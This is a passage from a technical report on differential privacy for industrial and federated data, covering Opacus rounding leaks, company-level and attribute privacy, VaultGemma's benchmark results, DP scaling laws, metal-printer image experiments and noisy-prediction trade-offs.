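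Rounding can make the leak much worse. Wang and colleagues found that recent versions of Opacus round the divisor down to a whole number. For q = 1%, the divisor is 1,000 with 100,000 records but 999 with 99,999. This changes the noise by 0.1%, and an attacker can use a million parameters to measure the noise to within about 0.07% in a single step. Over 1,000 steps, the attacker could tell the two datasets apart almost perfectly. With 100,050 records, removing one would leave the divisor at 1,000 and reveal nothing this way, but the definition has to hold for every pair of neighbours. The manufacturer can avoid the whole problem by fixing the divisor at 1,000 regardless of the number of records.

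## Protecting a company rather than a record

Correct sampling and a fixed divisor make the manufacturer's ε accurate, but that ε applies only to individual machine records. Many trade secrets are facts that thousands of records share, such as a furnace temperature, a supplier's discount or a defect rate. Record-level differential privacy is designed to let people learn such facts.

Suppose the manufacturer runs its furnace at 847 °C, a setting that took years to find, and has logged 10,000 production runs. It releases the average temperature with Laplace noise at ε = 1. If it clips each reading to between 0 and 1,000 °C and treats the number of runs as public, one run can change the average by at most 0.1 °C, so the noise has a scale of 0.1 °C. A rival learns the setting to within 0.3 °C 95% of the time. Even at ε = 0.1, the average error is only 1 °C.

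The release satisfies the definition because removing any one run barely changes the average. To hide the setting, the noise would have to cover a change in all 10,000 runs at once. Its scale would be 1,000 °C, the whole range of possible readings.

Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, point out that differential privacy does not aim to protect facts about a whole population, so trade secrets can leak even when a company uses it. For example, insurance quotes from a trained model may reveal how many men and women the insurer covers. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, give the example of a cloud provider that shares performance logs but wants to hide its mix of server types, which no single record contains.

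Leaving out the sensitive column often doesn't help, because other columns are correlated with it. Jiang and colleagues say an outsider can infer what a plant makes by looking at its electricity use. Electricity use might also reveal how hot the plant's furnace runs.

### Making the company the unit of privacy

If the unit of privacy is the company, the guarantee covers all of a company's records together. In federated learning, each company sends the server an update, which is a list of changes to the parameters. The server clips each company's whole update to the bound C, as DP-SGD clips one example's gradient. It then sums the clipped updates, adds noise with multiplier σ, and divides the result by the number of companies.

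With a noise multiplier σ of 1, the noise on each number in the average is C/10 for ten companies and C/10,000 for ten thousand. In a model with a million parameters, the length of the whole noise vector is about 100 times the maximum length of the true average for ten companies, and about a tenth of that maximum for ten thousand.

Small groups also lose the benefit of random sampling. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) notes that when the participants are organisations, all of them typically take part in every round, so sampling may not amplify privacy. The table applies the formulas for private training to 100 rounds at δ = 10⁻⁵.

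| Companies | Taking part in each round | σ | Noise in each averaged number | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | C/10 | 92 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.6 | 0.76C | 6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | C/10,000 | 92 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | C/1,000 | 6 |

At an ε of about 6, ten companies need some 760 times as much noise in each number as ten thousand companies.

In an early test of the effect on accuracy, *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017) divided images of handwritten digits among simulated clients, giving each client 600 images, mostly of only two digits. At ε = 8, the shared model classified 78% of digits correctly with 100 clients, 92% with 1,000 and 96% with 10,000, compared with 97% without privacy. With 100 clients, the privacy budget ran out after 11 rounds, even though that group had the loosest δ. The larger groups held repeated copies of the same images,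 so their advantage came from the number of clients, not from more varied data.

These results make the method look slightly better than it is. Geyer and colleagues set the clipping bound to the median length of the clients' updates without adding noise to that median. They acknowledge that this is, strictly speaking, a privacy violation. They also didn't test groups as small as ten.

If each of ten companies adds enough noise to hide its own update, the average has noise of about 0.32C per number instead of 0.1C. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a farm deployment in which adding noise at each site made the shared model worse than one trained on a single site's data. Adding the noise during aggregation, inside protected hardware, was still workable.

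Company-level protection is useless to a company that releases only its own data. Removing that company's data leaves an empty dataset, and every output must be nearly as likely with the empty dataset as with the real one, so the outputs can carry little useful information. Very large firms are a problem even in big groups, because one firm can make up most of a total. Statistical agencies have special rules for such firms.

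### Letting each company protect its own records

*On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* argues that hiding a whole organisation may be stricter than necessary. It proposes that each organisation choose its own ε and δ for its individual records.

Tertulino (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, simulated record-level protection with five care units from a hospital database, using a shared model to predict which patients would die in hospital. With the same noise multiplier at every unit, ε ranged from 1.2 for the largest unit to 9.1 for the one with the least training data.

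The model ranked patients by risk almost as well as before. Its AUC-ROC, the probability that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, fell from 0.898 to 0.896. AUC-PR, which is more sensitive to false alarms when deaths are rare, fell from 0.255 to 0.215, and training took four times as long.

The stated ε values are probably too low for real records. Before training, Tertulino balanced the data by adding artificial records blended from real ones. One real record can therefore affect several training examples, but the privacy accounting treats each example separately.

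More importantly for trade secrets, this protection covers single hospital admissions, not facts about a care unit. A model could still reveal that one unit has an unusually high death rate, just as the furnace average reveals the manufacturer's setting.

### Protecting a chosen fact

A company may instead want to hide one particular fact and share the rest. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework lets the data owner specify what to protect:

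- a set of secrets, such as "the average temperature is between 840 and 850 °C";
- the pairs of secrets that a rival must not be able to tell apart, such as that one and "the average temperature is between 850 and 860 °C";
- a set Θ of probability distributions that might have produced the data.

Let X be the data. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-Pufferfish private if, for every distribution θ in Θ, every specified pair of secrets s and s′ that are both possible under θ, and every set T of outputs,

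P[M(X) in T | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · P[M(X) in T | s′, θ] + δ.

Zhang and colleagues use this framework to define attribute privacy, in which the secret is a property of a whole column, such as its average. The inequality resembles the one for differential privacy, but its probabilities come from the data as well as the noise. Unlike differential privacy, the guarantee therefore assumes that Θ includes the distribution that produced the data and that the records are independent draws from it. Independence is doubtful in a supply-chain ledger, where one sale can create several related records.

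The amount of noise depends heavily on Θ. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a dataset has two yes/no columns for four people. The owner wants to publish the number of "yes" answers in the first column while hiding the number in the second. The noise depends on how much a person's answer in the second column might shift the probability of a "yes" in the first.

| Assumed range for the probability of a "yes" in the first column | Scale of the Laplace noise |
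|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1/ε |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 2/ε |
| 0 to 1 | 4/ε |

If the data owner assumes nothing about the probability, they add as much noise as differential privacy would need to protect all four people as a group. An owner who wrongly assumes the narrowest range adds only a quarter of the noise that might be necessary, so the true ε can be four times the stated one.

Attribute privacy works best when the published figure is only weakly related to the secret. The manufacturer could publish its on-time delivery rate and hide its furnace temperature with little or no noise. If customers want the defect rate and it depends closely on the temperature, noise that hides the temperature also makes the defect rate inaccurate. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) describes a related definition with weaker assumptions, in which the owner must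 know the relevant distributions only for the sensitive properties, not for every column.

Lin and colleagues measure summary statistic privacy by the highest probability with which any attacker can guess the secret to within a chosen tolerance. Ordinary noise does badly by this measure because its average is zero, so most of it cancels when the readings are averaged. If the manufacturer added noise with a standard deviation of 50 °C to each of its 10,000 readings, the average would typically be off by only 0.5 °C.

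Their method instead divides the possible values of the secret into bins and changes the data so that the secret moves to the middle of its bin. With bins of 20 °C, an average of 847 °C falls between 840 and 860, so the manufacturer adds 3 °C to every reading and shares data with an average of 850 °C. A rival who thinks every temperature in the bin is equally likely can guess the true average to within 1 °C only 10% of the time. The largest shift is 10 °C. Lin and colleagues' lower bound implies that any method with this much protection must sometimes distort the data by more than 9 °C, so the bins are close to the best possible.

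The 10% figure depends on what the rival believed beforehand, which the manufacturer may not know. The method also covers only one secret. Unlike differential privacy, it has no rule for adding up the loss over repeated releases, and a ledger that answers queries every day needs one. For example, if a second release used bins that started 10 °C lower, the rival would learn that the average was also between 830 and 850 °C. Together, the two releases would narrow it to between 840 and 850 °C and double the rival's chance to 20%.

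### Pooling data when companies choose their own ε

Companies in a consortium may disagree about how much privacy they need. In *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to examine who joins if each participant can choose its own ε.

Each participant holds one number between 0 and 1, such as a company's defect rate, and wants to estimate the average of the distribution the numbers come from. Those who join add Laplace noise to their number and share the average of the noisy numbers, while the others use only their own number. Because each participant has a single number, protecting the record also protects the company.

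Each participant tries to minimise a burden, which for a member of a group of k is

variance of the shared estimate + c · k^α · ε.

Here c is how much the participant cares about privacy, and α sets how the privacy cost changes with group size. This cost falls as the group grows (α below 0) if members see only a securely computed total, which hides each contribution among the others. It rises (α above 0) if every extra member who sees the data is another potential adversary. A participant who stays out has no privacy cost but is left with the full variance of a single number.

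A member that chooses for itself picks

ε = (4 / (k^(2+α) · c))^(1/3).

A planner minimizing the total burden would replace k^(2+α) with k^(1+α), making every ε larger by a factor of k^(1/3). Members choose too much noise because each bears all the harm from its own loss of privacy but shares the loss of accuracy with everyone else.

With three members, c = 1 and α = 0, each member would choose an ε of 0.76, while the planner would choose 1.10. The variance of the shared estimate is about 1.5 with the members' choice and 0.9 with the planner's. Staying out gives a variance of 1, so pooling with self-chosen noise is less accurate than not pooling. The example illustrates the incentive but is not a realistic consortium, because at these privacy costs all three members would do better to stay out under either choice.

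The next table shows how the variance changes in large groups of n potential members, leaving out constant factors.

| How privacy cost changes with group size | Each member chooses its own ε | One ε for all members |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (α = −1) | everyone joins, variance 1/n^(1/3) | everyone joins, variance 1/n |
| Stays the same (α = 0) | no lasting group of everyone, variance does not shrink with n | everyone joins, variance 1/n^(1/3) |
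| Rises in proportion (α = 1) | variance does not shrink with n | variance does not shrink with n |

When 1,000 companies each choose their own noise and α = −1, the variance falls by a factor of roughly 10, compared with roughly 1,000 under a well-chosen common ε. Large groups that choose their own noise can improve their accuracy only if α is below −1/2, whereas a common ε allows improvement for α up to 1/2. Bassily and colleagues prove that a common ε comes within a constant factor of the planner's best result, even though companies can stay out.

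The common ε must still suit the most cautious participant. In an example with five participants and α = 0, four have c = 0.1 and the cautious one has c = 0.4. The common ε that minimises the total burden is 1.71, which gives the cautious participant a burden of 1.02. Staying out has a burden of 1, so it leaves. By the same formula, an ε of 1.3 would reduce its burden to 0.96 and keep it in.

These proofs cover averaging one number per participant and assume that everyone knows everyone else's privacy costs. Bassily and colleagues leave repeated averaging, as in model training, to future work. Their result is still a good reason for a consortium to agree on one ε before it starts.

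### Hazardous methods that many records describe

Private training also does not keep dangerous knowledge out of a model when many records contain it. Suppose many of a chemical company's batch records describe a process that someone could misuse to make a weapon. A model trained on them with record-level privacy can still learn the process, just as a rival can learn the furnace temperature.

By definition, the protection fades quickly as the number of records grows. If a model trained without any of these records would describe the process with a probability of one in a million, training at ε = 1 with one such record can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in a million, leaving δ aside. With five records, the limit is about 150 in a million. From 14 records on, the limit exceeds a probability of 1, so differential privacy no longer prevents the model from learning the process, although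 the model may still not learn it.

Making the company the unit of privacy would restore the limit if only one company's records described the process, but not if many companies in the consortium used that process.

Defenders of differential privacy can reply that it is meant to let analysts learn facts shared by many records. Zhang and colleagues write that its designers wanted analysts to learn global properties of a dataset without sacrificing individual privacy. A definition that hid every shared fact would also hide the patterns that make a forecasting model useful. The inequality applies in the same way to harmless and hazardous patterns, so someone has to decide which facts a model may learn and who may use the model.

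That reply is right about the definition, but the company still has to protect itself separately. Organisations that train models together already rely on access rules. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects. All said their projects operated under legal contracts, which covered matters such as who could use the model and the penalties for violations. Some said that techniques such as differential privacy were unnecessary for their use.

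Contracts don't stop an attack, as Kuo and colleagues note, but they give the other parties legal means to retaliate. Those means may be enough to protect information such as a supplier's discount, because a court can award damages if it leaks. For a hazardous method, a penalty after the leak comes too late, so the company has to keep the relevant records out of training or restrict who can query the finished model.

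## Experiments on the accuracy of privately trained models

The manufacturer can use privacy accounting to calculate a valid ε for its training run, but it needs experiments to find out how well the finished model will work. The largest experiment with a close comparison involves text rather than machine data. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it had trained from scratch with DP-SGD.

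### VaultGemma's setup and scores

The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model that Google trained on the same text as its earlier Gemma 2 models. Google split the text, which contains 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with one sequence as the unit of privacy. The program sampled sequences independently rather than relying on shuffling, then padded or trimmed each batch to a fixed size.

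VaultGemma's training added little noise per step compared with the manufacturer's. Each number in the averaged gradient had noise of 0.614C/518,000, where C is the clipping bound. Over a billion parameters, this gives a noise vector of length 0.037C, or about 4% of the bound. In the manufacturer's first setup, the noise vector was as long as the bound itself. VaultGemma has a thousand times as many parameters, which adds noise, but its batches were more than 500 times larger, which more than offset the increase. The noise could still be large relative to the true average gradient, which is usually much shorter than C.

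Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences. Each sequence counts as one record, so δ is slightly above 1 divided by the number of records. The usual advice is to keep δ far below that value. A smaller δ would have meant reporting a somewhat larger ε.

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of about the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

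| Benchmark | Task | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-c | Harder school science questions | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-e | Easier school science questions | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
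| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 50 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, with no options to choose from | 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 3 on all seven tests. The gap is 3 points on questions about social situations and 28.5 points on trivia, where the model has to recall a fact. On the harder science questions, VaultGemma scores barely better than guessing. It scores about 62% on BoolQ, roughly what a program would score by always answering "yes".

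Google's researchers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This is a fair but rough summary of the table. GPT-2 beats VaultGemma on three of the six tests reported for both, and it has about 50% more parameters. GPT-2's ARC-c score also looks doubtful, because it is higher than Gemma 3's even though GPT-2 scores 20 points lower on the easier questions. The HellaSwag scores also need care, because the technical report lists them as obtained without worked examples in the prompt, while Google's model card lists ten for VaultGemma.

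### Which facts private pretraining loses

Gemma 3 is a newer generation than Gemma 2, so some of its lead may be unrelated to privacy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) added a comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of text as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters. They had each model write Wikipedia articles from their titles. Another language model then split the generated articles into single claims and checked each against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that passed.

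| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and related topics | 43.2 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Science topics, all created after 2020 | 39.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

The most striking result is in the science row, where VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2. VaultGemma's training text probably included the science articles, which didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2.

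Some of this loss is an intended effect of the privacy guarantee. *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), explains that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. Many of the facts in a trivia quiz are probably rare in the training text, so a weak TriviaQA score is to be expected.

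But private training can also fail to teach a model facts that appear many times. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated each fact between 1 and 60 times in every pass through the data. After 15 passes without noise, the model recalled even facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none of the facts, including those that had appeared 900 times in total.

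These thresholds come from a very small experiment and don't carry over to large ones. VaultGemma, for example, learned many facts at ε = 2. But the thresholds do suggest what could happen when a factory trains a model on a modest number of records, where a rare fault may appear only a few dozen times.

### How the scaling laws work

Google used scaling laws, which predict a model's loss before training, to help choose VaultGemma's size, batch size and number of training steps. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out the first version of these laws in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They trained each size without noise and at 18 noise levels, for up to 128,000 steps, and recorded how the loss fell.

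McKenna and colleagues varied the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size, rather than ε. With C = 1, this ratio is the size of the noise in each number of the averaged gradient. They assumed that batch size and ε affect the loss almost entirely through this ratio, because the privacy noise is usually much larger than the natural differences between batches. This assumption let them run every experiment with a batch size of only 1,024. To predict the loss for a batch of 500,000 at ε = 2, they used a privacy accountant to find the ratio that setup requires, then looked up the loss they had measured at that ratio.

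A search through all the setups that use 10²² arithmetic operations and data from 100 million people found that the best private model has about 100 million parameters. Without privacy, the best model for the same amount of computing would have about 10 billion. The private model should also be trained on far more text for its size. The usual advice without privacy is 20 tokens per parameter, whereas for ε between 1 and 10 a good number is typically between 1,000 and 100,000. VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps used 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or about 53,000 per parameter.

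Copying a setup from non-private training can therefore be a serious mistake. McKenna and colleagues tested this with data from 10 million people and 10¹⁹ operations. A model with 335 million parameters and batches of about 1,300, close to what non-private scaling laws recommend, did very badly at most values of ε. A well-chosen setup matched the best of their three baselines with a fifth of the computation.

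For VaultGemma, Google's researchers refitted the laws with more careful tuning of the learning rate. The model's final loss was within 1% of the predicted value. This is good evidence that the laws work for language models, but it doesn't test them on sensor readings or images.

### Why data and batch size have to grow together

The part of the scaling laws that concerns noise applies to any kind of data, because it follows from the privacy accounting alone. For example, the manufacturer's first setup had 100,000 records, batches of 1,000, 1,000 steps and σ = 1. The table gives rough estimates of the effect of changing the data or the batch size while keeping the number of steps, ε and δ the same.

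| Change | Records | Batch size | σ needed | Noise in the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Ten times the batch size | 100,000 | 10,000 | about 7 | about 70% |
| Ten times the records | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 0.6 | about 60% |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10% |

As in the earlier example, larger batches use each record more often, so σ has to rise. More records let σ fall, but not far below 1, because sampling doesn't make up for very little noise in a step. If the batch size and the number of records both grow tenfold, each record is used as often as before, σ stays the same, and every noisy sum contains ten times as many gradients.

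McKenna and colleagues found the same pattern across a wide range of settings. More computing, more data or a larger ε gives diminishing returns if the others stay fixed. For example, with data from 100 million people and ε = 1, extra computing barely reduces the loss beyond about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters.

McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take data from a billion people, even at ε = 10. The manufacturer has one ten-thousandth as many records, so it will probably have to train a much smaller model or start from one that someone else has already trained.

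### Private training since VaultGemma

Before 2025, the largest privately trained models had hundreds of millions of parameters, so VaultGemma was a substantial increase in size. No larger open model seems to have followed it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model.

Recent work has tried to improve accuracy by changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the optimizer only processes gradients that already contain noise. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) tested Muon, an optimizer now popular for training large models. Without privacy, Muon gave the best results at every batch size. With privacy, it was best or nearly best on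 a standard set of images. On a language model with 30 million parameters, it did best only with small batches, and the older optimizer Adam did better near the best batch size.

In the same experiments, the best batch size was roughly ten to a hundred times larger with privacy than without, but there is no simple rule for finding it. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that the common method of increasing the batch size until the noise per step stops falling much fails when the number of passes through the data is fixed, because doubling the batch size then halves the number of steps. The best batch size depends on both ε and the available computing power, so the manufacturer can't just copy Google's.

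### Camera images from a metal printer

There is much less evidence from industrial data. *Explainable Differential Privacy-Hyperdimensional Computing for Balancing Privacy and Transparency in Additive Manufacturing* (Jalil Piran, Errahmouni Barkam and colleagues, 2025) used images from a machine at NIST that builds metal parts by melting powder with a laser. A camera inside the machine took 1,000 frames a second while the machine built a single nickel-alloy part. The task was to sort frames into eight classes, according to which of four stripes the laser was working on and whether it was over solid metal or an unsupported overhang. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

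The experiments used five well-known image networks trained with DP-SGD, with one frame as the unit of privacy. The table shows their accuracy on 1,610 test frames.

| Network | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30.93% | 45.28% | 52.30% | 75.22% | 81.18% |
| GoogLeNet | 12.48% | 12.98% | 23.85% | 82.48% | 83.73% |
| AlexNet | 42.98% | 53.11% | 55.78% | 58.20% | 56.27% |
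| DenseNet201 | 41.12% | 51.99% | 69.13% | 77.70% | 86.89% |
| EfficientNet B2 | 32.24% | 35.22% | 40.81% | 57.20% | 56.46% |

Accuracy fell sharply with less training data. At ε = 1 and with only 1,000 training frames, ResNet50's accuracy was 13.66%, barely better than guessing. With 3,500 frames, the best network, AlexNet, reached 61%.

The size of the noise explains the collapse. ResNet50 has about 25 million parameters. Using all 1,000 frames in a single step would require less noise than each step of a longer run. Even then, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, σ would have to be about 3.2, and the noise vector would be 16 times as long as the longest possible average gradient.

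These numbers are still a poor guide to how much privacy reduces accuracy. The comparison has no scores for the same networks trained without noise, so some of the loss could come from small training sets or poor tuning. Jalil Piran and colleagues also list a second set of results under "RDP" (Rényi differential privacy). RDP is a way of accounting for privacy loss, not a different way of training, so the two sets should be similar. Yet DenseNet201 at ε = 0.8 scores 52% in one set and 17% in the other. Changing the accounting method is unlikely to cause a 35-point gap, so chance or tuning probably has a large effect on these results.

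### Whether the rival method is private

Jalil Piran and colleagues built a method to compete with DP-SGD, and it reached 94.43% accuracy at ε = 1. It turns each frame into a list of 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, adds up the lists for each of the eight classes, and adds Gaussian noise to the sums. It then assigns a new frame to the class whose sum is most similar to the frame's list. In principle this needs one noisy query instead of thousands, much like a request for a few totals from a ledger.

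However, the stated ε doesn't hold, because the program sets the noise according to the largest Euclidean length of any list in the training data, and that length is itself private information. Removing the frame with that list would change the size of the noise. Using a fixed bound would easily fix this flaw, since a list of 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1 can't have a length above √1,000, or about 31.6. A typical list has a length of about 22.4, so the fixed bound would require about 1.4 times as much noise.

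Retraining causes a bigger problem. After the first pass, the program goes through the frames again. Whenever it misclassifies one, it adds that frame's list to the right sum and subtracts it from the wrong one. A single frame can enter the sums again on every pass, and can also change which other frames the program gets wrong. The published algorithm adds noise only once, at the end, and only enough to hide one list. Jalil Piran and colleagues say in their analysis that every pass needs its own noise, but they use the same ε for ten passes as for one. They also chose an important setting by comparing the method's accuracy on the private data, and didn't count that towards ε either.

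A corrected version could well beat DP-SGD on this dataset, but it would have to be run to confirm this. If the program made only one pass, the noise used for the result labelled ε = 0.6 would be enough for a valid ε of about 0.85, leaving aside the choice of settings. Accuracy at that noise level was 91%, although retraining may have helped.

Even a valid guarantee would protect only one frame. Jalil Piran and colleagues want to keep part designs and process settings secret, but thousands of frames share the same design and settings, just as the manufacturer's production runs share a furnace temperature. All the frames also come from a single part, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that the model would work on another part. The eight classes describe the laser's position, not whether the metal has a flaw, although the paper calls the task defect detection.

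### Pumps and sensor readings

Several newer tests use federated learning, but on simulated data. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) tests models that classify a simulated pump as healthy or as having a leaking cylinder, a blocked inlet or a worn bearing. At ε = 0.01 per round, there was so much noise that all the private models did badly, and their results varied widely between runs. As ε rose, two of the private methods approached the accuracy of the non-private method. The total ε over all rounds can be many times larger than these per-round values.

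Training a model with other factories may not improve its accuracy if the noise is strong. *Private Federated Learning for High-dimensional Time Series* (2026) reports simulations of many related sensor readings over time, in which the shared model under strict privacy may be no more accurate than one a single participant builds alone. With moderately weaker privacy, sharing clearly improved accuracy in most settings. The farm deployment described earlier had the same problem when each site added its own noise.

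There seem to be few published accuracy figures for private training on data from real engine wear or bearing faults. The table therefore lists the printer results alongside the two language-model tests with the clearest comparisons. The next part describes one of these, a fine-tuning test.

| Test | Records | Unit of privacy | ε | With privacy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma on HellaSwag | about 12.7 billion sequences | 1,024 tokens | 2 | 39% | 61% (Gemma 3 1B) |
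| GPT-J writing about new AI topics | 20,355 articles | 512 tokens | 8 | 32% | 38% |
| Printer frames, ResNet50 | 1,000 frames | one frame | 1 | 14% | not given |
| Printer frames, AlexNet | 3,500 frames | one frame | 1 | 61% | not given |

None of these tests protects a whole company, customer or machine. Anyone who needs such protection should expect lower accuracy than the table suggests.

### Starting from a public model

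A company with few records can start from a model that already works on public data and use its own records only to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task. It can also leave most of the model unchanged. If the manufacturer in the ResNet50 example took a network trained on public images and retrained only the last layer, it would train about 16,000 parameters for eight classes, instead of 25 million. With the same 1,000 frames in a single step at ε = 1, the noise vector would shrink from 16 times the clipping bound to 0.4 times.

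Pretraining also reduces how much the model has to learn from noisy gradients. When Ramesh and colleagues repeated their test of invented facts on a GPT-2 without pretraining, it needed 30 repetitions per pass at ε = 1,311, which provides almost no privacy, and it learned nothing at stricter settings. The pretrained version could still learn some facts at ε = 30.

However, public pretraining helps much less when the private data cover something new. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles newer than its training text, which ends in 2020. They used LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters. Some articles covered science, where the model probably knew many of the concepts already. Others were about AI products that didn't exist in 2020. The table shows the percentage of claims that passed the check.

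| Version of GPT-J | Science | New AI topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 56.1 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 53.6 | 33.8 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 53.5 | 31.6 |

On science, private fine-tuning kept over a third of the gain. On the new AI topics, it kept about a fifth at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8, where the model scored below the starting model, though that drop may be chance. Factory data are probably more like the new AI topics, because training on photographs of cats and cars teaches a network little about melting metal powder, and a language model's training data don't include the vibration of a particular pump.

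The other objection is that public data may contain secrets too. Private fine-tuning protects only the records used for fine-tuning. Google's researchers warn in *VaultGemma* that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because it may already have memorized personal details from the web. The manufacturer may not mind, since its own records are protected, but the people and companies whose information is in the public text might. The guarantee also fails for any company document that was already in the public data. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this overlap, which would also have inflated their results, by choosing articles newer than GPT-J's training text.

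Even so, private fine-tuning is the version Google now presents to businesses. Sinha (June 2026) demonstrated it in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, using Gemma models and the software behind VaultGemma, and defined the goal narrowly as protecting the fine-tuning data from extraction. A company that also wants a guarantee for the public text can fine-tune VaultGemma instead, but VaultGemma is a weaker starting model.

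If no suitable public model exists, a simple model may be better. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh showed in 2021 that simple models using hand-designed image features could beat deep networks trained privately from scratch. The manufacturer's engineers may already know which few measurements predict a breakdown, such as bearing temperature or vibration strength at certain frequencies. A model with 20 parameters needs far less noise than one with a million. With 100,000 records, batches of 1,000 and σ = 1, its noise vector would be about 0.4% of the clipping bound, smaller than VaultGemma's.

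## Experiments comparing noisy predictions with private training

The manufacturer could train its breakdown model in the ordinary way, keep it on its own server and add noise to each prediction it sends to customers. This method is called private prediction. Every answer uses up some of the privacy budget, whereas a model trained with DP-SGD can make any number of predictions without using more of it.

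Which option is more accurate therefore depends on how many predictions customers need. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) reported the first experiments comparing noisy predictions with private training.

### Noise on scores and noise on votes

One private prediction method adds noise to the model's output scores. The noise has to cover the largest change in the scores that one training record can cause, and for neural networks nobody knows how to calculate a useful limit. Some simple models do have one. If a linear model's training includes a penalty of strength λ that keeps the parameters small, replacing one of N records changes the scores by at most

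2K / (Nλ),

where K limits how steeply the loss can rise (√2 for the usual loss) and every input has a length of at most 1. With 100,000 records and λ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.003. For 100 predictions at a total ε of 1 and δ = 0, the noise needs a scale 100 times as large, or 0.28.

The other method works with any model. The owner splits the records into separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. One record affects only one model, so it can change only one vote. The program then picks a label at random, with a probability proportional to

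e^(ε × votes / 2),

where ε is the budget for that prediction. The 2 is there because a changed vote both adds to one label's count and subtracts from another's.

Suppose the manufacturer trains 250 models on 400 records each. For a customer's pump, 180 models predict a breakdown and 70 don't. With δ = 0 and a total ε of 1 shared among 10 predictions, the customer receives the majority's prediction 99.6% of the time. This falls to 63% with 100 predictions and 51% with 1,000.

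### Private training wins after a few predictions

Van der Maaten and Hannun first tested linear models on images of handwritten digits, with 256 models in the vote. They compared both private prediction methods with DP-SGD and two simpler forms of private training. One adds noise to the finished parameters, and the other, loss perturbation, adds a random term to the loss before training starts.

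At ε = 1 and δ = 0, voting was the most accurate method for small numbers of predictions, but loss perturbation overtook it at about 80 predictions. At δ = 10⁻⁵, loss perturbation and DP-SGD did at least as well as voting for any number of predictions. Adding noise to the scores performed poorly throughout. Voting was more competitive when there were few training images, because averaging over many models partly compensates for the weakness of each.

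The test may even have favored voting. Van der Maaten and Hannun's printed formula omits the division by 2, so the true ε of their votes could be up to twice the stated value. If their program uses the printed formula, voting would fall behind after about 40 predictions instead of 80 once the error is corrected.

They also tested a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Without privacy, the network was 86.6% accurate. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD became more accurate than voting after about five predictions. Even at ε = 5, the best private model was at least 30% less accurate than the non-private one.

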